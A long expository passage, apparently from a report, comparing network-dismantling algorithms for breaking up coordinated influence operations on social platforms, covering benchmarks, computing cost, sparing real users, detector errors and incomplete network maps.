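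A platform that suspends the whole set at once should use the target measure, because the network never passes through the intermediate stages. If investigators must approve accounts one by one and might have to stop early, the trajectory matters, and they would do better to follow the order from explosive immunization or CI.

#### Why the learned methods do not lead

Stable-AGDM with reinsertion was the best learned method by failure-aware rank, with an average rank of 8.26. FINDER was the only learned method to complete all 185 networks, but it removed far more nodes than CoreHD. The other learned methods did worse mainly on large networks. LLM4CN completed only 55% of the networks and took a median of 4,676 seconds on those, while CoreHD and BPD had medians below two seconds.

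Much of the learned methods' success also came from reinsertion, an ordinary clean-up step that cut GDM's median from 0.161 to 0.122 and Stable-AGDM's from 0.195 to 0.114. Loop-breaking methods rely on reinsertion too, so a ranking of complete algorithms is weak evidence of which initial score is best.

Yang and colleagues tested the learned methods as released, without retraining them on the same data, so better training might change the result. The earlier *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* compared 13 methods by trajectory area, and a learned method, GDM with reinsertion, had the best overall average.

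CI had the smallest area on 19 of the 25 social networks in that comparison. But on a corruption network of 309 people, CI's area was almost three times that of GDM with reinsertion, which needed only about 20 removals. An influence operation may resemble a covert network more closely than it resembles a friendship network, but this is only one case.

### A second benchmark with different winners

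Another benchmark appears to contradict these rankings. In *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that CI and GND, which uses spectral methods to find its splits, performed most consistently. On their 800-node graphs with a few large hubs, CI removed 38% of the nodes, GND 40% and CoreHD 47%. On graphs with many small clusters, they removed 59%, 60% and 70%, respectively.

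The two studies addressed different questions. Hu and colleagues used synthetic graphs of 100 to 800 nodes and 11 real communication networks with fewer than 200 nodes each. Their main target was to reduce the largest connected component to 1% of the original nodes. On a 100-node graph, this means that no two surviving nodes may be linked, while an 800-node graph may keep components of up to eight nodes. Breaking loops is not enough to meet such a strict target, because the remaining trees still need extensive cutting.

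Hu and colleagues also left out most of the leading methods in Yang and colleagues' study. They didn't measure BPD, Min-Sum or any learned method, and they excluded explosive immunization because their version stalled on 28 of 30 attempts. They used a Python rewrite of CoreHD but ran CI as a compiled program from the original code. The result is good evidence that CI beats this version of CoreHD on small graphs with a strict target, but it doesn't show that CI beats BPD.

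Betweenness also did badly in their tests because they calculated it only once, at the start. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness, with a median of 0.234 when they calculated betweenness once and 0.103 when they recalculated it.

The results on real networks show how much loops matter. One network had 127 nodes and 129 links, so it was nearly a tree, and CI met the 1% target by removing 8% of its nodes. In the other ten networks, CI had to remove about half. An operation with a few hubs and many single-link commenters would resemble the nearly tree-like network, while a team of agents that all repost one another would be at the other extreme.

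For an operation of a few hundred accounts, an analyst can run several methods and keep the smallest set that meets the target. Simulated annealing, which changes the set one account at a time and occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck, is also worth trying. Braunstein and colleagues found that it beat Min-Sum on small graphs when they let it run slowly enough, but its results worsened as the graphs grew.

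### How running time grows

The simplest way to run CI is to rescore and re-sort every account after each removal. The running time then grows slightly faster than the square of the number of accounts, so a network ten times as large takes more than 100 times as long.

Morone and colleagues reduced the growth in running time to N log N in 2016 by storing the scores in a heap, where each score sits above up to two others that are no larger. This keeps the highest score at the top without sorting the rest. After each removal, the algorithm updates only the nearby scores that could have changed and moves them to their new places. This takes few moves, because a heap of 200 million scores has only about 28 levels.

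With this method, a single processor dismantled a random graph of 200 million nodes in less than 2.5 hours with CI's distance L set to 2, and in about 5 hours with L set to 3, including reinsertion.

Batch removal also saves time. If the algorithm removes 0.1% of the original accounts before each rescoring, it needs at most 1,000 rounds, however large the network is. But accounts in the same batch may do the same job, like the two chained bridge accounts in the earlier example.

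Both shortcuts work best when accounts have few links. The 200-million-node graph averaged three links per node, so a typical node had about nine others two steps away. If accounts had 200 links each, each account would have about 40,000 others two steps away and 8 million three steps away, ignoring overlaps.

At L = 2, removing one account can change the score of every account within three steps of it. If that means rescoring 8 million accounts, and each score depends on the links of 40,000 others, one removal requires about 320 billion look-ups. This takes nearly an hour at 100 million look-ups a second, so a million removals would take about a century. At L = 1, by the same estimate, each removal would take less than a tenth of a second. On a densely linked platform, an analyst would therefore have to use L = 1 or a simpler method.

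Recounted betweenness becomes too slow on much smaller networks. Calculating betweenness once takes time proportional to the number of accounts multiplied by the number of links. For 100,000 accounts with seven links each, that is about 35 billion operations, and reaching the target might take 10,000 recalculations. At 100 million operations a second, this would take about 40 days.

Estimates of BPD's running time conflict. Morone and colleagues, who include CI's inventors, extrapolated that BPD would need about 3,000 years for 200 million nodes, assuming its running time grows with roughly the square of the number of nodes. But *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* lists a running time proportional to the number of links, and BPD was among the fastest methods in Yang and colleagues' tests. Which estimate applies probably depends on whether the software recalculates after every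 removal or after a batch. The 3,000-year figure is no reason to rule out BPD for a network of a million accounts.

Min-Sum's core calculation also grows in proportion to the number of links, and CoreHD's running time grows roughly in proportion to N on sparse networks. Published runs on more than 10 million nodes include these three:

| Method | Network | Nodes | Average links |
|---|---|---|---|
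| CI | Mexican phone records | 14.3 million | 3.5 |
| Min-Sum | Random graph | 100 million | 3.5 |
| CI | Random graph | 200 million | 3 |

All three networks were very sparse. They show that these algorithms can handle a platform's number of accounts, but not its number of links.

### When size is a real obstacle

Suppose a platform has a billion accounts with 200 links each. Each link joins two accounts, so there are 100 billion links. Storing both endpoints at 8 bytes each takes 1.6 terabytes. Four bytes are enough to number a billion accounts, so using 4 bytes per endpoint halves that to 0.8 terabytes, which a large server can hold in memory.

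Min-Sum would need far more memory, because it also keeps a list of numbers for each direction of every link. Braunstein and colleagues allowed times up to 35, which means about 70 numbers per direction, or about 56 terabytes in total at 4 bytes per number. CoreHD stores little beyond the links and a count for each account, so it is the more realistic choice at this size.

But a platform would rarely want to dismantle its entire graph. If a billion-account platform behaved like the median network in Yang and colleagues' tests, CoreHD would remove 107 million accounts, nearly all of them belonging to real people. It makes more sense to run the algorithm on the much smaller network of an operation that investigators have already detected.

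Reported operations range from a few dozen accounts to the 200,000 suspected accounts that X announced. With 50 links each, 200,000 accounts would have 5 million links, which would take up 80 megabytes. Yang and colleagues' tests included networks several times that size, so a fast method such as CoreHD should run easily on a network this large.

A coordination network of the same 200,000 accounts could be much larger. If every pair shared some suspicious behavior, the network would have about 20 billion links and take up 320 gigabytes. Dropping weak links would shrink the file but also change the dismantling set. If nearly every pair really should be linked, no small dismantling set exists, so a faster algorithm won't help.

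The whole platform graph matters when investigators want to know how the operation's accounts reach one another through real users, or when they don't yet know which accounts belong to the operation. Finding those accounts is a detection problem that comes before dismantling, and it may involve comparing far more pairs of accounts than the dismantling algorithm handles.

Speed also matters because the network keeps changing. If agents open new accounts every hour, the platform may want to recompute the takedown set every hour. That is manageable for a detected operation but much harder for a graph with 100 billion links. After a small change, CI can update nearby scores with little computation, but a different choice early in the sequence can alter all the later ones, so adjusting an old solution may not give a good new one.

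Frequent solving can also make the list unstable. Min-Sum's sets differed by nearly a fifth between runs on the same network, so accounts could move on and off an hourly list for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Investigators who use such a list to decide whom to review should fix the random tie-breaks and keep accounts already under review on the list until the review is finished.

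## Sparing real users and counting the cost of each removal

In the 34-account network, Collective Influence (CI) removed the relay first. Suppose the relay is a real journalist who replied to all three fake news brands to correct their stories. The links would not change, so a platform that suspended the top-scoring account would remove her and leave the fake brands online.

Activists who argue with several of an operation's accounts face the same risk, as do popular users the operation targets. The Iranian network that Meta removed tagged real journalists and politicians, and each tag adds a link to the tagged person on a map of mentions.

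### Removing only confirmed accounts

Constrained dismantling protects real users by removing only confirmed operation accounts. Let O be the set of these accounts in a network of N accounts. The platform looks for the smallest subset of O whose removal leaves no component with more than t × N accounts, where t is the removal target.

This protection can make the set larger. With a target of one third, removing the journalist alone would be enough, because it leaves three groups of 11. If she has to stay, the platform needs three removals, such as the three hubs. With a target of 10%, the three hubs were already the best answer, so sparing her requires no extra removals.

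Sometimes no permitted set meets the target. Suppose 66 other real users reply to the journalist and to nobody else. The network now has 100 accounts, 33 of which belong to the operation. Removing all 33 leaves the journalist and her 66 contacts connected. The largest component still contains 67% of the original network, so no permitted set can meet a target of 10%, or even 50%.

An analyst can check for this before running any algorithm. Hu and colleagues point out that the largest component never grows as more accounts are removed. Removing all of O therefore shrinks it as far as any permitted set can, and if it is still above the target, no permitted set will work. The check takes one pass through the links. When a permitted set does exist, finding the smallest one is still NP-hard.

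A failed check may only mean that real people are talking to one another, which a platform has no reason to stop. The analyst can instead delete the real users from the map and see how the operation accounts connect to each other. In the example, this leaves three separate components of 11 accounts each, even before any takedown, because only the journalist connected the hubs.

### Operation accounts in real networks

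If operation accounts make up at least 90% of a network, removing them all always meets a 10% target, because at most 10% of the accounts remain. None of the 19 retweet networks that Di Marco and colleagues built from state-backed campaigns comes close to that 90% share. In 11 of them, operation accounts made up under 6% of the total.

| Network | Accounts | Operation accounts | Share left if all of them go |
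|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (fourth dataset) | 10,141 | 7 | 99.9% |
| Cuba | 11,512 | 422 | 96% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5,875 | 2,148 | 63% |
| Spain | 275 | 140 | 49% |

The last column is only an upper limit on the largest component, since the remaining accounts may split into disconnected groups. In the Russian network, that would require the seven removed accounts to have connected more than 10,000 others. A split is more plausible in the UAE network, but nobody has published the test. The shares also depend on the control group that researchers added for each campaign, made up of ordinary users who had used the same hashtags at about the same time. A larger control group would have made the operation look smaller.

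To study how well placed the operation accounts were to spread posts, Di Marco and colleagues linked two users if one had reposted the other. They then applied a "disparity filter", which keeps a link only if it carries an unusually large share of a user's reposts, and kept the largest connected component of what remained. Twitter itself had identified the operation accounts, so the labels are more reliable than a detector's output.

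They then simulated cascades on the 16 networks with at least 500 accounts, using the same kind of model as Radicchi and Castellano, with an activation probability of 0.3. They started cascades from all the operation accounts and, for comparison, from the same number of accounts in the network's dense core and from the same number of random accounts. They ran each simulation 20 times.

Random accounts usually did worst. Operation accounts often did as well as core accounts. They did better in most of the Iranian networks and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, but generally worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai networks. The number of operation accounts explained little of this variation (the correlation was 0.14, not statistically significant), so their position probably mattered. The three strategies ranked much the same at probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

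The result was different for the 2019 UK election, where the researchers reconstructed repost cascades and counted the ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. They compared this count with the highest that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved anywhere in the cascade. Their algorithm finds that maximum exactly by working from the ends of each cascade back to the original post. At every account, it records the best result if that account is coordinated and the best if it is ordinary.

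Across 4,116 cascades, coordinated accounts did well mainly in small ones, and in larger ones they typically achieved about 10% of the maximum. The maximum is a harsh standard, because no operator can know a cascade's shape in advance. But Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, had already found that the placement of these accounts looked much like random placement.

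The 2026 study tested whether the two methods explained the difference by extracting cascades from the state-backed networks and applying the UK measure to them. Most of the operation accounts scored close to the maximum, so the difference probably comes from the data. The UK campaign may have been weak, or the detector may have picked out the wrong people, such as sincere activists.

The Iranian and Cuban results mean that confirmed accounts can be worth removing even where their removal wouldn't fragment the network, because their posts may still spread well through a network that real users hold together. However, the study didn't simulate removing these accounts, and its model leaves out recommendation systems, timing and differences between posts.

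### Giving each account its own cost

Constrained dismantling sorts accounts into those the platform may remove and those it may not. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (Ren, Gleinig and colleagues, 2018) allows for cases in between by giving each account i a removal cost wᵢ. The aim is to minimize the total cost of the removed accounts instead of their number. If every cost is 1, this is ordinary dismantling.

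Their method, GND, is the one that repeatedly splits a network in two. To find a cheap split, it labels each account +1 or −1 according to its side. A link between accounts on the same side costs nothing, while a link that crosses the split costs

wᵢ + wⱼ − 1.

Finding the split into equal halves with the lowest removal cost is NP-hard. GND therefore allows the labels to be any real numbers, which turns the task into finding an eigenvector of a matrix built from the links and costs. A computer can approximate this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random list of numbers by a related matrix. In the resulting "spectral cut", accounts with negative numbers go on one side and the rest on the other.

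GND still has to choose which accounts to remove so that every link crossing the split loses at least one of its two accounts. The set with the lowest total weight is a minimum weighted vertex cover. An efficient algorithm can find a cover with at most twice the minimum weight for that split.

In the 100-account network, suppose a split puts the journalist on one side and the three hubs on the other. Three links cross the split, each joining her to one hub, so removing either her or all three hubs would cut them. If every account has the same removal cost, removing the journalist has the lowest total cost. If an account's removal cost equals its degree (its number of links), removing her costs 69 and removing the three hubs costs 33 in total, so generalized network dismantling (GND) would remove the hubs.

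However, degree is a poor measure of harm to real people. Basing cost on it protects celebrities, but gives the lowest cost in the network to the 66 users who only replied to the journalist, along with the automated followers. A platform would do better to base cost on evidence, with a cost near zero for confirmed operation accounts and one high enough to prevent removal for accounts it believes are real. If a crossing link joins two protected accounts, no permitted removal can break it, and the platform needs a different split or a different target.

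Ren and colleagues used degree as the cost in most of their tests, measuring the total as the share of the network's links that the removals deleted. On a social network of hamster owners, Min-Sum brought the largest component down to 80% of its original size by removing about 5% of users. Those users were such large hubs that removing them deleted 40% of the links. When deleting the same share of links, random removal brought the largest component down to about 75%, and GND brought it down to 62%.

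So Min-Sum did worse than random removal, but on a measure it doesn't try to minimize. A link remains only if both of its users do, so deleting 40% of links by removing users at random takes about 22% of users, more than four times Min-Sum's 5%. If each wrongful suspension does roughly equal harm, Min-Sum's result is much better.

GND's relative advantage is also smaller on big social networks. To halve the largest component of Pokec, a Slovak network of 1.63 million users, GND had to delete 69% of the links, compared with 91% for Min-Sum. On a crime network of 754 people, a version of GND with a clean-up step needed to delete 3%, compared with 10% for Min-Sum.

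### Cutting links instead of accounts

Removing the journalist deletes 69 links, but only three of them lead to the operation. Cutting those three would separate her from the hubs and leave her other conversations intact. *Underestimated cost of targeted attacks on complex networks* (Ren, Gleinig and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument for networks in general. Removing an account means deleting all its links, so we can reproduce any removal by cutting links, but we can also cut only the few that matter.

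They tested a link-cutting method called HPI-Ncut, which repeatedly splits a network where few links connect the two sides. The table shows how much each method improved on random account removal when removals were counted by the number of links cut. The measure is the size of the largest component, averaged over all possible limits on the number of links cut.

| Method | US political blogs | Hamster owners | Average of eight networks |
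|---|---|---|---|
| CI | −3% | −10% | 16% |
| CoreHD | −28% | −17% | 5% |
| Min-Sum | −14% | −8% | 23% |
| HPI-Ncut (cuts links) | 56% | 64% | 73% |

Measuring cost by the number of links removed favors a method that cuts links. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what a cut costs in practice. *Rewiring the Majority* (2026), which models how opinions shift on a network, also found that the least costly intervention depends on the costs assigned to each. Targeting users lost much of its apparent advantage once influential users cost more to target, and changing links became the least costly option when the assigned costs were moderate. The threshold varied between datasets, and the method added links instead of cutting them.

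Cutting a link on a platform means stopping posts from passing between two accounts. The platform could stop recommending one account's posts to the other's followers, or disable reposts of particular posts. Such limits suit accounts that are suspected but not confirmed to be fake, and real users who keep passing on an operation's material.

Evidence from real reposts is discouraging. Furukawa and Tsugawa (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion*, used records of who shared what and who followed whom on Twitter and the Chinese site Douban to estimate which users would still have received each item if the platform had blocked certain links. Deleting 10% to 50% of the links reduced the cascades to only about half their original size, even under the optimistic assumption that each user could have received the item from just one person.

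One reason is that many users shared an item that nobody they followed had shared before them. They must have found it some other way, perhaps through search or recommendations, so cutting follow links could not have stopped them. The researchers also chose links based on their position in the whole network, without singling out those that led from an operation. A platform that limits one operation's posts everywhere, including in recommendations, might do better with far fewer cuts.

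### Limited budgets and known sources

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*, ask which k accounts a platform should block to limit the spread from a known set of sources. This is closer to a platform's situation than fragmenting a whole graph. Their method repeatedly simulates which links would pass a post on. For each user the post would reach, it finds the accounts that lie on every route from the sources and credits each of them, because blocking any one would protect that user. It then picks the k accounts that together protect the most users and checks the choice on fresh simulations.

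On a network of 1.13 million YouTube users, blocking 100 accounts, fewer than 0.01% of the total, cut the estimated number of users reached by 44.3%, from about 80,900 to 45,100. But the problem's rules forbid blocking the sources, so all 100 are bystanders who would have passed the material on. This is the reverse of constrained dismantling. If the sources are the operation's accounts, removing them would reduce the simulated spread to zero without blocking anyone else.

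Once the sources are gone and real users are sharing copies, a platform might still use the list from Chen and Wang's approach to decide where to add warnings or slow down reposting.

Even a small removal budget can exceed the number of accounts worth suspending. In the wartime data from Elmas and colleagues, 147 of the 178 accounts that had retweeted misleading posts had done so only once. After the other 31 were removed, each further removal would have eliminated just one misleading retweet, and many of those 147 accounts may have belonged to sincere users.

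### When the platform isn't sure who is real

All these methods depend on identifying which accounts belong to the operation, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to an operation, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of real users. It flags 950 of the operation's accounts and 990 of the 99,000 real users. More than half of the flagged accounts belong to real people, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly.

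The result depends heavily on how common operation accounts are:

| Operation accounts among 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Real users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

For 99% of the flags in the middle row to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real user in 10,000. A second check can help. If it confirms 90% of the flagged operation accounts and 2% of the flagged real users, 855 operation accounts and about 20 real users remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag an activist group that posts the same links at the same time from the same office.

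Yu and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Removing Malicious Nodes from Networks*, build this uncertainty into the choice of accounts. They minimize the expected value of

α₁ × (real users removed) + α₂ × (links cut between removed and remaining real users) + α₃ × (links from remaining malicious accounts to remaining real users),

where the three α weights reflect how much the platform cares about each harm. If the platform knew every label, the best choice would be to remove all the malicious accounts and nobody else. Since it has only probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, and they solve an easier version whose answer they round to a set of removals.

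In one test, they assigned suspicion scores from a hate-speech detector to 500-user samples of Facebook, with one user in ten malicious. When all the terms in the loss had equal weight, their method had an average loss of 39.6, compared with 72.3 for removing everyone whose probability of being malicious was above a fixed cutoff. When removing real users had the most weight, their method's loss was 5.9, compared with 60.8 for the fixed cutoff. The fixed cutoff had a lower loss only when the weight on leaving malicious accounts online was much larger than the others.

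The formula has an uncomfortable consequence for well-connected people. Take one suspected account whose b contacts are all certainly real and will all remain. Removing it lowers the expected loss if the probability that it is malicious exceeds

(α₁ + α₂b) / (α₁ + (α₂ + α₃)b).

With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this threshold is 90% for an account with one contact, 73% for ten and 67% for 100. The formula accepts weaker evidence against accounts with more contacts because they could influence more people if they were malicious. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a journalist with 100 contacts could lose an account on evidence too weak to suspend someone with one contact. A platform that uses such a formula should also set a minimum standard of evidence for everyone.

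### Are bridges more likely to be mistakes?

Dismantling algorithms tend to select connectors, the accounts that link different parts of a network. If a detector flags both a real user who talks to several parts of an operation and an automated commenter that only promotes its main account, the algorithm is more likely to choose the real user, because that user can look like a connector.

Suppose a platform removes 100 of the 1,940 flagged accounts in the example. If an account's position in the network were unrelated to whether it belongs to a real person, about 51 of the 100 would be real people. If each wrongly flagged user were three times as likely to be chosen as an operation account, the number would rise to about 76. But operators also create accounts to connect groups, and if operation accounts were three times as likely to be chosen as real users, the number would fall to about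 26.

These ratios are invented, and the measured evidence is indirect. In the Iranian and Cuban networks, confirmed operation accounts were well placed to spread posts, which suggests that some operations occupy important positions. But Radicchi and Castellano found that good spreaders are often poor bridges. Kramer and colleagues classed all seven of their top-ranked accounts as human, but their ranking didn't look for bridges. Also, 87% of all the accounts in their data were human, so seven random picks would have given the same result more than a third of the time. Yu and Vorobeychik placed the malicious accounts on the network at random, so their test can't show which positions real operations occupy.

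The state-backed datasets contain both confirmed operation accounts and ordinary users, so they would allow a direct test. A researcher could run a detector on them, apply a dismantling algorithm to the flagged accounts, and compare the share of ordinary users among the accounts it selects with their share among all flagged accounts. Until someone does this, a platform should not assume that a detector's average error rate applies to the accounts that dismantling selects.

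### Checks before an account is removed

Since a place in a dismantling set isn't evidence against an account, reviewers should work through these checks:

1. Look for evidence that ties the account to the operator and doesn't depend on its place in the network, such as shared devices, payment records or login patterns. If similar posting put the account on the map, that similarity can't also serve as independent confirmation.
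2. Consider innocent explanations. The account may belong to an activist, a journalist, a customer of the same scheduling service or a target of the operation. Someone who knows the language and the local politics should read its posts.
3. Find out who owns the account. An operator may have hijacked or bought it, in which case a real owner may need it back. The owner may also be an employee who doesn't know whom they are working for, like the staff of the Russian research platform that OpenAI described.
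4. Base the decision on deception, and ignore which side the account takes. Ren and colleagues warn that dismantling can become censorship if a government or company decides what counts as misinformation.
5. If doubt remains, limit recommendations or reposts for a fixed period while the review continues, and leave the account online.
6. Record the reason for each suspension, tell the user, and send any appeal to a different reviewer.

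Before a large takedown, the platform should also estimate what share of the accounts on its removal list belong to real users. If careful reviewers check 300 randomly chosen accounts from the list and find no real users, the platform can be about 95% confident that real users make up less than 1% of it. The platform should draw a separate sample from the accounts that dismantling ranked highest, because the error rate could be high among the bridges even if it is low across the whole list.

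## When accounts and links are missing from the map

The calculations so far assumed a complete map. Removing the relay from the 34-account network leaves three groups of 11 only if the map contains every account and link, and platforms rarely have such a map. Holme and Saramäki (2021), in *A Map of Approaches to Temporal Networks*, describe the same problem in vaccination, where planners usually know only the contacts that people can reliably report.

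A map of an influence operation can lack four things:

- operation accounts that nobody has detected
- links that the analyst can't see, such as private messages
- activity on other platforms
- control from outside the platform, by a person or program that instructs the accounts directly

Suppose two of the three hubs also exchange private messages. Removing the relay then leaves those two hubs and their 20 followers connected, so the largest component has 22 accounts (65%) instead of the predicted 11 (32%). The table shows this case and some others. Removing the relay was the best choice for a target of one third, and removing the three hubs was the best choice for a target of 10%.

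| Missing from the map | Largest component without the relay | Largest component without the three hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 (32%) | 1 (3%) |
| A link between two hubs | 22 (65%) | 1 (3%) |
| A second relay, linked to all three hubs | 34 of 35 (97%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| A group chat among the 30 followers | 33 (97%) | 30 (88%) |
| A program that instructs all 34 accounts | 33 (97%) | 31 (91%) |

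Removing the hubs still breaks up the network when the unseen links lead to a hub, because those links disappear with it, but not when the followers are also connected to each other through links that bypass the hubs.

A platform's map can miss accounts and links that exist on other platforms. In March 2026, Meta described an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Pages, separate from the 35-account network it reported in August. Meta believes the operation began in 2024 on X, where dozens of invented Americans shared each other's posts. At least one persona had accounts on both Instagram and X, so removing its Instagram account would leave it active on X. Two personas that never interact on Instagram may also be in regular contact elsewhere.

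### Control from outside the platform

In principle, better data could fill the other three gaps. An analyst who learns of a hidden account or link can add it to the map and run the algorithm again. Outside control is a harder problem because the true hub is not an account, so the platform cannot remove it.

We can draw the program in the last row of the table as an extra node linked to each of the 34 accounts. Any accounts left after a takedown are still connected to each other through the program. The platform has to remove any 31 of the 34 to leave no more than three under common control. For N accounts and a removal target t, it has to remove at least (1 − t) × N, as in the shared-URL network where every account was linked to every other.

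The takedown would meanwhile appear successful on the platform's own map. With the three hubs removed, none of the 31 remaining accounts would have a visible link to another, yet the program could still tell them all to promote the same story that afternoon. The program created the visible links through its instructions, and it can have the remaining accounts form new ones.

In an experiment by Orlando and colleagues, a shared goal was enough for simulated agents to coordinate, so an operator could instruct each agent once and never contact it again.

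Breaking the visible links between accounts still disrupts fake popularity, and it is more effective against an operation whose staff learn what to promote by watching each other's posts. But when language models run the personas, a platform should assume they are under common control unless it has evidence otherwise.

### How much a partial map costs

Researchers usually measure the effect of missing data by deleting parts of a copy of a known network, using the incomplete copy to choose removals, and carrying them out on the original. Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues did this in *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack* (2014), using random networks of 2,500 nodes that averaged four links each. Some networks had a few very large hubs, while in others most nodes had similar numbers of links.

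In the networks with hubs, hiding 25% of the links and adding the same number of false ones made little difference. Even with 75% of the links hidden and as many false links added as there had originally been true ones, halving the largest component took hardly any more removals. A hub with 400 links still has about 100 after losing three quarters of them, so it still stands out. Errors made more difference when the goal was to shrink the component to less than half its original size.

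Networks without hubs were more sensitive, and missing links did more harm than the same number of false ones. This makes sense because a missing link can leave open a route the analyst thinks is closed, while a false link may only waste a removal. For networks without hubs, Melchionna and colleagues recommend a looser standard for deciding that a link exists. An analyst could follow that advice when planning removals, but a link that meets only a loose standard is poor evidence against an account.

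Otsuka and Tsugawa (2019), in *Robustness of network attack strategies against node sampling and link errors*, tested CI on four networks of 10,000 to 23,000 nodes. One of these, a map of connections between the networks that make up the Internet, has enormous hubs, and 30% missing links and 30% false links barely affected the result there. On the other three, CI's ranking changed more than a simple degree ranking did, and with large errors CI did no better than degree. A CI score also depends on links farther from the account, so more errors can affect it.

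Missing accounts are usually a bigger problem than wrong links. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, studied four criminal networks with 17 to 139 members, including a London gang and part of the 'Ndrangheta mafia. They ran 1,000 simulations for each method and level of missing data. With 20% of members missing, even the leading methods could lose much of their effect. Wrong links did comparable harm only when they affected a large share of members.

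The trajectory area measures how much of the network stays connected during the removals. In the 'Ndrangheta network, it averaged 0.33 with complete data, and Yeung and colleagues estimated that it rose by about 0.07 for every 10% of members missing from the data. At that rate, missing 20% of members would raise it to roughly 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a network that never splits. Part of the increase presumably arises because nobody can remove a member they don't know about.

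A very incomplete map can still be better than none. Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, simulated epidemics in 1,000-person networks modeled on people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. Without immunization, the average outbreak infected 58% of the population. Immunizing the 15% with the most known contacts cut this to 11% when the map was complete and to 42% when 80% of the people were missing from it. Immunizing people at random worked less well in every test.

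Otsuka and Tsugawa found that a random sample of nodes was much less useful than one built by following links outward, because following links tends to reach the hubs early. On the Internet map, degree ranking worked about as well with a 30% sample of this kind as with the whole network. Investigators who trace contacts from a confirmed account sample in a similar way. But CI was much less effective in three of the four networks once the sample fell to 50% or less, so degree may be the safer ranking when large parts of an operation are unknown.

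These results are encouraging for a "Mother-Child" network, where the main accounts stand out even on a poor map, but much less so for a team of similar agents that all repost one another. Most of the experiments also hid accounts and links at random, whereas an operator has reason to hide the important ones. When Yeung and colleagues simulated a criminal group that rearranged its contacts to disguise its leader, centralized networks became noticeably harder to break up.

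### Choosing accounts from a partial map

Some methods need hardly any of the map. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed acquaintance immunization, in which randomly chosen people each name a random acquaintance, who is then vaccinated. Someone with 100 contacts is about 100 times as likely to be named as someone with one. In networks with very large hubs, random vaccination has to cover almost everyone to stop an epidemic, while this method has to cover only about 25% of people.

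In the 34-account network, a randomly chosen account has a 9% chance of being a hub, while a random neighbor of that account has a 91% chance, because the 30 followers and the relay link only to hubs.

Full knowledge of the network still works better than choosing random acquaintances. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes a simulated epidemic in which vaccinating ten people a day reduced the infection peak from 437. The peak fell to 174 when the people were chosen at random, 62 when they were random acquaintances and 16 when they were those with the most contacts. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) narrowed the gap by asking each person for an acquaintance who had more than a certain number of contacts.

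Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, took another approach. They looked at n random nodes at a time, removed the one with the most links and repeated. With n = 1 this is random removal, and with n equal to the whole network it is ordinary degree ranking. On random networks of a million nodes without large hubs, n of about 10 was nearly as good as seeing everything. The remaining disadvantage shrinks in proportion to

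e^(−αn) / n,

where α depends on the network. When a network has very large hubs, n has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size, which for a million nodes is about 14. The method assumes that the analyst knows the true number of links for each node in view, which private messages could make impossible.

Another option is to guess the missing links. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information*, scored each unlinked pair of nodes by the neighbors they shared, giving more weight to neighbors with few links. They added links between the highest-scoring pairs to the map, then chose the nodes with the most links for removal. In networks with hubs, this helped when up to about 60% of the links were missing, but beyond that the guesses were too inaccurate to help.

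On the 34-account map, any two hubs share the relay, which has 3 links, so their score is 1/3. Two followers of the same hub share only that hub, which has 11 links, so their score is 1/11. The method would therefore predict links between the hubs first, including the private channel in the earlier example.

With less than 24% of links missing, Tan and colleagues even did better with guessed links than with the complete map. This is probably due more to degree ranking, which isn't optimal even on a perfect map, than to the value of the guesses.

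Investigators can also improve the map as they go. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested a version of acquaintance immunization that started with an incomplete list of people and added everyone the interviewees named. In the networks with hubs, it generally did at least as well as a version that started with the full list. When 40% to 80% of the people were missing, acquaintance methods overtook degree ranking.

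A platform could do the same by starting with accounts it has confirmed are part of the operation, reviewing the accounts they amplify most often, and then tracing the contacts of any that it confirms are also part of the operation. The accounts they amplify most are only candidates for review, since a journalist whom the operation tags every day would be near the top of the list.

### Does a smaller component mean less information gets through?

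Even a perfect map may be a poor guide to disrupting the flow of information. Ghavasieh, Bertagnolli and De Domenico (2022), in *Dismantling the information flow in complex interconnected systems*, modeled information as something that spreads along links the way heat does. The amount that has moved from node i to node j by time τ is an entry in the matrix

e^(−τL),

where L is the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for every link.

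Researchers removed nodes by degree, betweenness and two other measures of position, recalculating these measures after each removal, and tracked how much information the average node received from the others. They used synthetic networks of 256 nodes and four real networks of 188 to 450 nodes (human brain regions, a worm's neurons, European air routes and the Chilean power grid). Removing well-placed nodes often disrupted the flow no more than removing random ones, unless they removed a large part of the network. Position mattered more in sparse networks and over short times.

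The model is a limited guide to takedowns. Heat leaves one place when it moves to another, but a repost leaves the original in place. None of the real networks tested was a social network, and the tests did not include Collective Influence (CI).

Over long periods, the measure also barely changes under some kinds of fragmentation. Given enough time, information spreads evenly within each component, so each account in a component of 11 receives 10/11 of its information from the others. Removing the relay from the 34-account network therefore splits it in three but lowers the long-run average only from 97% to 91%.

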